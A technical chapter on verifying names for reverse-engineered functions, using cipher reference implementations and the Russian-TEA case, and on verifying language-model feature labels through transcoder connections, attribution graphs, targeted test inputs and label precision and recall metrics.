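A function that garbles an overlapping copy isn't a correct `memmove`. One that handles the overlap properly could be `memmove` or `memcpy`, because `memcpy` is allowed to handle overlap but doesn't have to. NIST's *Test case 1521* notes that the `memcpy` in Microsoft's Visual Studio seems to handle overlapping regions correctly. If callers regularly pass overlapping regions, the programmer probably meant to call `memmove`. If they never do, the analyst can't tell from the program's behaviour which name the source code used, but the difference doesn't matter for understanding this program.

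Programmers can miss this in their own tests. In *BENCHTESTS* (2019), a contributor to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, pointed out that the benchmark for `memmove` put its data in two separately allocated buffers. These could never overlap, so the benchmark was in effect measuring `memcpy`.

### Comparing with a known implementation

An analyst can easily work out by hand what `strlen` should return. A cipher's output is hard to work out by hand, so the analyst needs a reference implementation, a known correct version of the algorithm to run on the same inputs.

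One analyst in the study by Votipka and colleagues thought a piece of malware was using the Blowfish cipher. He downloaded an open-source version and compared its structure with the malware's encryption function. Then he ran both on a file of all zeros to see "whether it's real Blowfish or if it's been modified". This test works only if both programs use the same key, which an analyst can get, for example, by setting a breakpoint in the malware.

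A block of zeros works as a test input for Blowfish because the cipher mixes the key into the data over many rounds. The output depends on the key and on every step of the algorithm, so a change to almost any step should show up in it. Zeros would be useless for testing a copying function, since copying zeros into a zeroed buffer doesn't change it.

*Aligot* (Calvet, Fernandez and Marion, 2012) automated this comparison for obfuscated programs. Obfuscation can destroy the boundaries between functions, so the tool can't just pick out a function and call it. It records every instruction the program executes and the values each one reads and writes. It then looks for loops, because ciphers apply the same operations repeatedly, and groups loops together when one uses data that another produced. The values a group reads from outside are its inputs, and the values it leaves behind are its outputs.

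Calvet and colleagues illustrate this with a small program that encrypts text by combining it with a key using XOR. This operation compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The key is `DEADBEEFDEADBEEF`, the text is `CAFEBABECAFEBABE` and the result is `1453045114530451`. Aligot recovers all three, but also picks up a loop counter and some memory addresses that look like inputs. It therefore tries the recovered values in every order and combination on each reference implementation. If a reference implementation turns some of the inputs into one of the recorded outputs, Aligot reports a match.

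This works even when the code contains nothing distinctive. The cipher RC4 has no telltale constants, and none of the eight other tools in the comparison could find it in four samples of the Sality malware. Aligot found it in all four, although obfuscation had given each sample's code a different structure. But Aligot was slow, taking between four and 15 hours to process most of the malware samples.

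A match confirms only the part of the algorithm that Aligot compared. AES, a widely used cipher, performs its first and last rounds outside the main loop, so Aligot checks only the rounds in between. For RSA, which encrypts by raising large numbers to a power, Aligot can confirm the multiplication step but not the whole algorithm. Someone who reads "AES" in the results could easily assume that Aligot checked the entire cipher.

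### A cipher that was almost TEA

TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, encrypts eight bytes at a time with a 16-byte key. It runs for 64 rounds and uses the constant `0x9E3779B9`. Two malware families, Storm Worm and SilentBanker, used TEA, according to published analyses. Four of the eight other tools detected TEA in a sample of SilentBanker. According to Fan, Biswas and Garman in *R+R*, the constant was visible in the sample's code, and at least one of the four tools, Signsrch, relies on it to detect TEA.

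Aligot found TEA in neither sample. That didn't prove the label wrong, since Aligot might have extracted the wrong inputs or missed a loop. Calvet and colleagues therefore read the Storm Worm code themselves. It had the right block size, key size and constant, and its arithmetic looked much like TEA's, but the brackets were in different places.

During decryption, both ciphers split the block into two halves, $y$ and $z$, and repeatedly subtract a number from $z$. Let $k_2$ and $k_3$ be two parts of the key, let $s$ be a running total based on the constant, and let $\oplus$ stand for XOR. The malware subtracts

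$$16y + (k_2 \oplus y) + (s \oplus \lfloor y/32 \rfloor) + k_3,$$

while TEA subtracts

$$(16y + k_2) \oplus (y + s) \oplus (\lfloor y/32 \rfloor + k_3).$$

The real values are 32-bit numbers that wrap around when they get too large, but small ones are enough to show the difference. With $y=1$, $k_2=1$, $k_3=0$ and $s=0$, the two expressions give the same answer:

$$16 + (1 \oplus 1) + (0 \oplus 0) + 0 = 16$$

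$$(16+1) \oplus (1+0) \oplus (0+0) = 17 \oplus 1 \oplus 0 = 16$$

An analyst who tested the line only on these values would wrongly conclude that it came from TEA. With $y=1$, $k_2=2$, $k_3=3$ and $s=4$, the answers differ:

$$16 + (2 \oplus 1) + (4 \oplus 0) + 3 = 16 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 26$$

$$(16+2) \oplus (1+4) \oplus (0+3) = 18 \oplus 5 \oplus 3 = 20$$

Calvet and colleagues found the same faulty code on a Russian website and called the cipher Russian-TEA. They added a reference implementation of it to Aligot, which then matched it to the Storm Worm code and, to their surprise, to SilentBanker. The match with Russian-TEA is much stronger evidence against the TEA label than the earlier failure to match TEA. An analyst who trusted the label and wrote a TEA decryptor would get garbage from either malware family.

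Matching output from the whole cipher is close to decisive evidence, while a match on one line for one set of small numbers is weak evidence. The line runs 32 times in a full decryption, and each result feeds into the next round. The two ciphers could produce the same output only if the expressions agreed every time or their differences happened to cancel out.

A match is also stronger evidence when the output is large. An eight-byte block has $2^{64}$ possible values, so an unrelated function that scrambled its input would produce the right one about once in 18 quintillion attempts. Aligot tries many combinations of inputs, but even a million attempts would leave the chance of an accidental match at roughly one in 18 trillion. `strlen` needs a second test because its output is a small whole number that many functions could return. A match also shows only how the code behaved on that run.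 A cipher with a deliberate exception for one key would pass the test with any other key.

Relying on constants causes other errors too. In tests by Calvet and colleagues, the tool Findcrypt2 labelled an ordinary MD5 program as MD4, an older hash function with the same starting values. When the researchers replaced TEA's constant with two instructions that produced the same value, every tool except Aligot stopped recognising the cipher. Fan and colleagues later found tools that misidentified an ordinary mathematical matrix as AES, probably because AES stores one of its tables in the same form. None of the five tools they tried on MD5 recognised it in programs built with the Clang compiler.

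Fan and colleagues reproduced Aligot's original tests but couldn't run Aligot on their own, larger benchmark because it needs versions of a tracing tool that are no longer available. It is therefore unclear how well Aligot would do on modern programs. The Russian-TEA result doesn't depend on that, since anyone can check the two expressions by hand.

### Testing a guess about data

A wrong guess about data can produce a wrong function name. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that searches a hash table, a structure for looking up items quickly. Its name in the source code is `hash_find_index`. An earlier decompilation model, Idioms, wrote plausible-looking code but mistook the hash table for a tree and named the function `tree_find`.

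LOHRE uses language models to propose a layout for each data structure and then tests the layout by running the code. In the hash-table example, the models were unsure whether an eight-byte field held the address of another structure or a large number. LOHRE prepared two sets of inputs that were identical except for this field. The function read the second structure and completed its search when the field held a valid address, but crashed when it tried to use an ordinary number as an address. The field therefore holds an address. The test is weaker evidence for the name, because a tree could also hold an address in that position.

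Most tests don't end so clearly. LOHRE measures how far each run got by counting the distinct blocks of code it reached and the calls it made to outside functions. Getting further usually suggests that the layout is correct, since many functions reject badly formed input early. But 9.7% of the wrong alternatives got further than the correct layout because they triggered long error-handling routines. LOHRE therefore also gives the language model a short summary of how the program used the field.

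Jiang and colleagues tested the system on RealType, a benchmark of programs with known data structures, and on 4,280 functions from Windows components. They also ran it without execution, and without the store of evidence it builds from other functions in the same program. The scores are the percentage of data structures for which it recovered the correct layout and types.

| Version of LOHRE | RealType | Windows components |
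|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.85% | 35.6% |
| Without evidence from other functions | 41.03% | 10.0% |
| Without running the code | 19.28% | 9.2% |

On RealType, running the code helped more than evidence from other functions. In the Windows components, removing either hurt results about equally. Functions there often share a data structure without calling one another, and each uses only part of it, so running a single function can't reveal the whole layout. Even on RealType, emulation worked in only 83.8% of cases. In the rest, LOHRE used its untested guesses, and those cases still count towards the score.

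When Jiang and colleagues gave the language model the full record of every run instead of the short summary, accuracy on RealType fell to 30.33%. They think the long records made the useful evidence harder to find.

These figures are for types. Jiang and colleagues scored variable names separately, by exact match. Running the code raised that score only from 26.13% to 31.50% on RealType, but from 12.4% to 30.6% on the Windows components. The researchers didn't score function names. Knowing the data structures would probably help with naming functions, as the `tree_find` mistake suggests, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

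### What a confirmed name leaves open

A run tests only the path the program takes. Ten reverse engineers rated LOHRE's descriptions of functions and gave the lowest marks to its explanations of return values. Jiang and colleagues say this is because LOHRE works out a return value's meaning from one path and can miss the others.

A function can also have a path that almost no test will reach. Suppose `check_licence` accepts valid keys and rejects thousands of invalid ones, but also accepts a master key that a developer left in the code. The name is accurate, but anyone who relied on it would miss the master key, which is what a security reviewer most needs to know about. Malware authors create such paths on purpose. *Identifying Known Functions to Improve Malware Analysis* (Mouchet, 2024) explains that some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects that it is running in an analyst's test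 environment.

Patching out the detection can reveal the hidden behaviour, but forcing a program down a path may put it in a state that never occurs in normal use. Symbolic execution instead treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which conditions lead to each path. Every two-way branch can double the number of paths, so 20 branches in a row can produce more than a million. Analysts can sometimes cover every path in a small function, but rarely in a whole program.

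Running a function in isolation can't distinguish a licence check from a password check with the same instructions. Running the whole program usually can, but it doesn't always show what a function is for. A function that sends a user's documents to a remote server could be `upload_backup` or `steal_documents`. Both might send exactly the same data, and the right name would depend on whether the user had agreed to the upload.

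Most functions also have no reference to compare against. The 21 candidates Sibyl found in BusyBox were less than 1% of the functions it tested, and much of the remaining code in any program exists nowhere else. Some analysts whom Votipka and colleagues observed dealt with this by writing their own version of the code, based on what they expected it to do, and comparing the outputs.

Comparing a function's outputs with those of a rewritten version tests the function's proposed name only if the rewrite is based on that name. An analyst who suspects that a function calculates a late-payment fee should write the calculation from the company's published terms and then compare the outputs. If they translate the decompiled code line by line instead, the outputs will match whether or not the function has anything to do with late payments.

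## Checking a feature label against connected features

A neural network's layers run in a fixed order on every input, without call instructions, and each layer adds its output to the internal state that the next one receives. A feature is still connected to other features. Earlier features help set its activation, much as a caller sets a function's arguments, and later features depend on that activation, much as a caller depends on a return value. The network starts from the words of the prompt and ends with the words the model might output next. The meanings of these words are already known, like those of the strings and imported names in a binary.

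We can therefore use a feature's label to predict which other features connect to it. If a feature is correctly labelled "tourism", features for hotels or beaches might feed into it, but features for tax law probably shouldn't.

### Weights, output words and graphs

In each layer of a language model, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. The MLP makes connections between sparse autoencoder features hard to trace. Its neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether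 English surnames would activate that later feature too.

They get around this with a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output as a sum of a few directions. Each transcoder feature has one direction that it measures in the internal state and another that it adds to the state when active. For an earlier feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, let $d_s$ be the direction that $s$ adds and $e_t$ the direction that $t$ measures. The direct connection between them is the dot product

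$$w_{s\to t} = d_s \cdot e_t,$$

which doesn't depend on the prompt. If $s$ has activation $a_s$ on a particular token, its direct contribution to $t$ on that token is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

This works because the internal state is a sum of everything earlier layers have added, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Suppose $d_s = (3, 1)$ and $e_t = (2, -1)$. The connection is $3\times2 - 1\times1 = 5$, so an activation of 4 in $s$ contributes 20 to the input of $t$. If a second feature has a connection of $-6$ and an activation of 3, it contributes $-18$. Their total contribution is 2, which may not be enough to activate $t$.

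The same arithmetic links features to words. The dot product of $e_t$ with a word's starting representation estimates how strongly that word activates $t$ directly. For one feature in the small model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames. Similarly, the dot product of $d_s$ with the direction for an output word estimates how much more likely the feature makes that word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that these output effects tend to be more meaningful in later layers.

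Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic combine all these links for a single prompt in an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output words and some error terms. Its edges are contributions, calculated as above but also including information that attention carries between tokens. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can add to the output of every later MLP. The weight-based connection is then the dot product of $e_t$ with the sum of the directions that $s$ adds in the layers before $t$. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws such graphs for openly available models.

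### A feature that adds 6 and 9

Anthropic's work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers includes a clear case of a wrong label. The researchers took one feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because, in the texts that activated it, a number ending in 5 tended to come next. The feature actually activates when the model is adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

The feature promotes numbers ending in 5, so checking its effect on output words would not have exposed the mistake. The features that feed into it are more informative. In the attribution graph for the prompt `calc: 36+59=`, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into this feature, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5. Other features also feed into that last one, such as a feature for 7 plus 8.

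Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a feature that directly combines the two numbers can't be a general sum feature. Ignoring a constant, its input is $p(x) + q(y)$, where $p(x)$ is what the first number contributes and $q(y)$ is what the second contributes. Then

$$[p(6)+q(9)] + [p(7)+q(8)] = [p(6)+q(8)] + [p(7)+q(9)].$$

If the feature activates on both 6+9 and 7+8, the left side is more than twice the feature's threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then exceed the threshold, so the feature also activates on 6+8 = 14 or 7+9 = 16, neither of which ends in 5. A true "sum ends in 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate step, and the 6-plus-9 feature is part of that step.

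The correction drew on activation plots as well as connections. Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which settles whether a label is right for arithmetic prompts. Few features have a subject that can be tested this completely.

The connections were more useful outside arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the same feature active in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic citations. Someone who saw only the citations might label it "publication years". In one citation, the model has to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 came out in 1960, volume 36 came out in $1959 + 36 = 1995$, so the model needs to add a 9 and a 6. The attribution graph contains five features also seen in the arithmetic prompts,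 along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

This closely resembles the botnet function that turned out to check for an internet connection. The activating texts had almost nothing in common on the surface, but the connected features explained all of them.

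Connections can also refine a label that is already roughly right. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that activate when Claude says it lacks information. In the graphs, features that are active in nearly any conversation with a user switch these on, and features for familiar people and topics switch them off. The "can't answer" features are therefore more like a default that Claude overrides when it recognizes the subject than a reaction to hard questions, which would be hard to infer from the activating texts alone.

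### Labelling features from their connections

If connections are good evidence, a researcher should be able to work out a label from them without seeing any activating text. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on randomly chosen features from the ninth of GPT-2's 12 layers. They could calculate graphs for prompts that strongly activated a feature, but couldn't read the prompts. This was partly to avoid confirmation bias, since someone who has already read the examples may look only for connections that fit them.

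For one feature, the graph showed connections to a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. The researchers guessed that the feature activates on semicolons in citations with several references. The examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the researchers found no unrelated prompts among the strongest ones. They mislabeled another feature because some of its connections suggested estimated quantities and several others were uninformative. The study shows that the method can work, but it covered too few features to show how often.

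Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated the idea in two tools. The first, WeightLens, needs neither a collection of text nor a language model to write the label. It works through the layers in order:

1. It calculates the feature's direct connection to every token in the vocabulary and keeps the outliers, those more than 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above average, depending on the model.
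2. It finds earlier features whose connections are more than 3 standard deviations out, and takes over the tokens from their labels as further candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards any that don't activate the feature.

The remaining tokens become the label after different forms of the same word are merged. The tool can also add output words, but it has no comparable way to test them.

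The second step is useful because direct connections to words can be nonsense. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, one feature in layer 20 activates on "all", but its strongest direct connections are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It also has a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18 whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt "The team completed all", the layer 18 feature contributes 8.03 to the layer 20 feature, compared with 8.91 from the word "all" itself.

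WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the rest probably depend on context, so no single token activates them. Labels written from activating text also scored worse on those features, so the features themselves may be harder to describe.

CircuitLens labels features using text and a language model. It takes 100 passages that activate a feature to various degrees and calculates which earlier tokens contributed through attention. It then hides the other tokens and groups the passages by which features and attention components contributed. A language model labels each group separately and merges the labels. CircuitLens also identifies the words a feature helps to produce. For example, one feature in layer 21 activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs, and it helps to produce phrases such as "the basis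 of" and "based on".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared both tools with MaxAct*, a standard method that gives a language model 15 strongly activating passages. All the scores rely on a language model to write or judge test passages. Clarity measures whether passages written to fit the label activate the feature more than ordinary text does, and responsiveness measures the same for existing passages that fit the label. Both are close to label precision. Purity is closer to label recall, since it falls when the feature also activates on passages that don't fit. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation changes how often the labelled concept appears in the output. The averages below cover ten layers of Gemma-2-2B.

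| Features tested | Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For WeightLens | WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| For WeightLens | MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| For CircuitLens | CircuitLens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| For CircuitLens | MaxAct* | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

WeightLens labels are more specific but leave more out. Its lower purity makes sense, because a list of tokens that activate the feature on their own doesn't show what the feature does in context. CircuitLens does better on the first three scores, but only when it uses the same 2.3 billion tokens as MaxAct*. With 24 million tokens, its clarity falls to 0.43 and its responsiveness to 0.52. The faithfulness scores are too low for every method to be useful in choosing between them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think the scores are low because other features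 can usually compensate for a change to one transcoder feature.

One example shows what each kind of evidence misses. A public database labels a feature in layer 3 "snippets of python code using matplotlib" (matplotlib is a library for drawing charts). WeightLens found a direct connection to the token "receptor". That token activates the feature on its own, and many strongly activating passages contain it, so the public label left out a second, unrelated trigger. WeightLens also took "plots" and "plotted" from a strongly connected earlier feature, but neither word activates the layer 3 feature alone, so it rejected them and its label left out charts.

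### Nearly everything is connected

A direct call in a binary either exists or doesn't, whereas almost every pair of features is connected to some degree. A transcoder has far more features than the internal state has numbers, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles, and most pairs have a nonzero dot product. Ameisen and colleagues call the meaningless part of these connections interference. In an 18-layer research model, they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many had no clear relation to games. Even among extremely large positive connections, a significant share joined features that never activated together in about 150 million tokens. These connections resemble a constant in a binary that happens to equal a valid address, but such coincidences are normal in a network.

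The cutoff for which connections to keep is partly a matter of choice. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 22 of the roughly 16,000 features in each earlier layer would pass WeightLens's cutoff of 3 standard deviations by chance, which is why the tool needs its final test. Ameisen and colleagues also prune their graphs. For a prompt that asks the model to finish an acronym, one setting leaves 236 nodes and another leaves 27. An analyst who checks a label against the smaller graph may miss a connected feature that would have shown the label to be wrong.

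Data on which features activate together can filter out some of the interference. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each connection by the source's average activation, giving more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,w_{s\to t}$$

If the two features are never active together, the result is zero. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. Lindsey and colleagues used the same measure to trace a general "harmful request" feature back to features for particular kinds of harm, as expected from the label. But the adjustment can make a tiny connection look important just because two features are often active together. It also hides inhibition, since a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time as it.

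### What the replacement leaves out

Disassembly translates the program's own instructions, whereas an attribution graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features approximate the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts. To make a graph match the original on one prompt, they add the difference between the MLPs' outputs and the transcoder's back as error terms. An error term can contribute to any later feature, but it has no label and no incoming connections. In their graph for a sentence ending in "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's words, and most of the rest presumably began in error terms. When Claude refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled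 words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

Transcoders can miss information that a label depends on. In another of their blind studies, Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that a feature activates on past-tense words for catching. The strongest examples all contained "caught", with no synonyms, and always in the sense of "was caught". In the original model, the feature's activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. Most of the distinction was lost, so connections between transcoder features were a poor guide to it.

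Graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show that information moved from one token to another but not why. This is a serious gap when the task depends on which token the model attends to. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945 but doesn't explain how the model picked that option. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

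Neighbours' labels are usually guesses as well, and a wrong one can spread from feature to feature, as `encrypt_buffer` did through the backup program. WeightLens limits this by testing each borrowed token before passing it on. A researcher who is unsure of a neighbour's label can look at the neighbour's own top words and activating texts instead. Researchers also choose by hand which features to group in a graph, so they have some freedom to find the neighbours they expected.

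### What strong connections can rule out

These problems matter less for rejecting a label than for proving one. Interference can produce a few odd connections, but probably not a whole set that fits one idea. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They took the late-layer features that varied most across such prompts and traced their weight-based connections back to words. Two-digit numbers were among the top results. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so a token picked at random would be a two-digit number less than once in 500 tries. The top tokens aren't independent picks, because similar tokens have similar representations. Still, the label "wars" would be hard to defend for a feature with those connections, and this check doesn't depend on anyone's guess about another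 feature.

Connections are also more convincing when they appear both in the weights and in the graphs for real prompts. The link between the two "all" features in Gemma appears in both. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that most connections made sense once they kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 addition prompts. Across 20 prompts on the 18-layer model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. That correlation is high enough to take a strong link seriously, but not to trust every edge.

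A missing connection is weaker evidence, because the influence may run through attention or an error term. Connections alone also can't distinguish between labels that predict the same neighbours. The matplotlib feature has a strong connection from a feature for "plots", which fits both "code that draws charts" and "any mention of charts" equally well. Telling these two labels apart requires giving the model a sentence about charts that contains no code.

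## Testing a feature label with chosen and counterfactual inputs

Researchers test feature labels much as Sibyl tests function names, by choosing inputs and comparing the outputs with a prediction. They write some inputs that fit the label and some near misses, predict which will activate the feature, and run the model on all of them. For example, a sentence about charts that contains no code is a near miss for the label "code that draws charts" but fits "any mention of charts". If the sentence activates the feature, the first label is too narrow.

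Testing a feature is more complicated than calling a function like `strlen`, which takes one string and returns one number. A feature has a separate activation on every token, and each activation depends on the text before it. Researchers therefore often take the highest activation in a passage and count the feature as active if that is above zero or some other threshold.

### Label precision and label recall

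Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label as a prediction about which inputs will activate a neuron. Let $L$ be the set of test inputs that fit the label and $A$ the set of test inputs that activate the feature. Then

$$\text{label precision} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{label recall} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|A|}.$$

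Suppose a researcher tests the label "charts" on 100 texts. Twenty of them mention charts, 16 activate the feature, and 12 do both. Label precision is $12/20 = 0.60$ and label recall is $12/16 = 0.75$. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Eight texts mention charts without activating the feature, so the label is probably too broad. Four activate it without mentioning charts, so the label also leaves out something that activates the feature, perhaps the word "receptor".

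Inputs written to fit a label can measure its precision but not its recall, because nobody testing the label "charts" would think to write about cell receptors. To measure recall, researchers search ordinary text for passages that activate the feature and check how many fit the label. The agent built by Liu and colleagues can also insert every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. This can find unexpected triggers, but not ones that need a longer context.

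### Near misses and minimal pairs

Near misses are useful when several labels fit the same activating texts. For the feature whose strongest examples all come from wedding speeches, three short sentences can separate the candidates:

| Test sentence | "Weddings" predicts | "Proposing a toast" predicts | "Addressing a crowd" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bride's dress had a long train. | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
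| "To us," he said, and touched his glass to hers. | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Ladies and gentlemen, the ferry is running late. | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

If none of these activates the feature, it may need a combination, such as a toast at a wedding.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one respect, so any difference in activation must come from that change. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a feature in the model Qwen3-4B that a public database had labelled as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so they narrowed the label to "can't". A pair such as "I can't go" and "I won't go" would test the same distinction. But this pair changes the verb's meaning as well as its spelling, so researchers need several pairs to work out which difference affects the activation.

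Another feature, in Gemma-2-2B, activated on locks in program code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. Han and colleagues tried the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature did not activate. The label "locks" alone would have been wrong for most uses of the word.

Language models usually write the test sentences, which makes rare concepts easier to test. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt". The feature's label was just "belt". The label seemed to fit the natural passages that activated the feature, but new sentences written from the label didn't reliably activate it.

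Puri and colleagues use ordinary writing for the texts that don't fit a label, because a model told to avoid a concept may write unnaturally. But random texts rarely come close to fitting the label. Suppose a feature responds to all toasts but is labeled "wedding toasts". Every generated wedding toast would activate it and almost no random text would, so the label would get a nearly perfect score. A retirement toast would show that the label is too narrow, because it would also activate the feature.

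A feature can fail to activate on a sentence that fits its label even when the label is accurate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer.

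To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to judge them without knowing their source. The judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. About 6% of these apparently clear features therefore have large gaps that their examples don't reveal. Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity on average. A feature with arbitrary gaps may have no short label with high precision.

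### How GPT-4's labels did in 2023

The best-known test of this kind concerned the first large collection of machine-written labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and OpenAI released all 307,200 labels. GPT-4 also used each label to predict the neuron's activations, and the label's score was based on how well those predictions correlated with the actual activations.

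About 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6%, had labels scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues picked 300 of these at random. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the label. They checked the generated data by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and excluded the wrong and ambiguous ones.

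Average label precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50, and F1 was 0.56. So the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the inputs that fit their labels, and about half of the inputs that activated them didn't fit the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels still did much better than chance, since randomly matching labels to neurons gave an F1 of zero. But within this group, labels with higher GPT-4 scores didn't tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

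Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a perfect GPT-4 score. Imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. GPT-4's score uses ten texts, five chosen because they strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. Only a text containing "2001" can expose the error, and it would have to be among the random five. If a share $p$ of all texts contains "2001", the chance of that is

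$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of detecting the half-wrong label is about 0.5%. In a test of label precision, about half of the sentences would contain "2001", and precision would be near 0.50.

### Scores that favour the wrong label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turns this kind of failure into a general test of metrics. Its first example is a neuron that activates on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet". In the table below, intersection over union is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

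| Label | Label precision | Label recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For a feature that fires on pets, the label "pet" has the same precision as the narrower "dog" or "cat" and the same recall as the broader "animal", so neither measure alone is enough to choose the right label. Intersection over union is highest for "pet".

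Oikarinen and colleagues' missing-labels test takes the inputs that fit a correct label and marks a random half of them as not fitting, to imitate a label that is too narrow. Their extra-labels test marks random additional inputs as fitting until the number marked as fitting doubles, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change. They ran both tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons. A metric passed if its score fell at least 90% of the time in every case.

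Only five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, intersection over union, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most failures come from rare concepts. If a feature activates on one text in 1,000, a label that fits nothing is 99.9% accurate. Correlation also failed when calculated on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, the method Bills and colleagues had used. It then missed about 40% of the extra-labels changes in real neurons, for much the same reason that GPT-4's score misses "2001".

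Tests that rely only on generated inputs have the opposite bias, towards narrow labels, because a sentence written to fit "poodles" will activate a feature for all dogs. A metric must pass both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee that it is good.

The way researchers prepare test texts can also reveal where a feature activates. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined scoring data from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The activating examples are 17-token snippets cut around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak falls on the ninth token, the middle one. A rule that predicts activation only on the middle token gets an average correlation of 0.732 without using the label.

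In another common method, a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens match the label. In GPT-2 data, the real examples had 1.9 marks on average and the false ones 3.6. On 500 features that Chen had set aside for the purpose, a rule that only compared numbers of marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models that had read the labels. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on real and false examples.)

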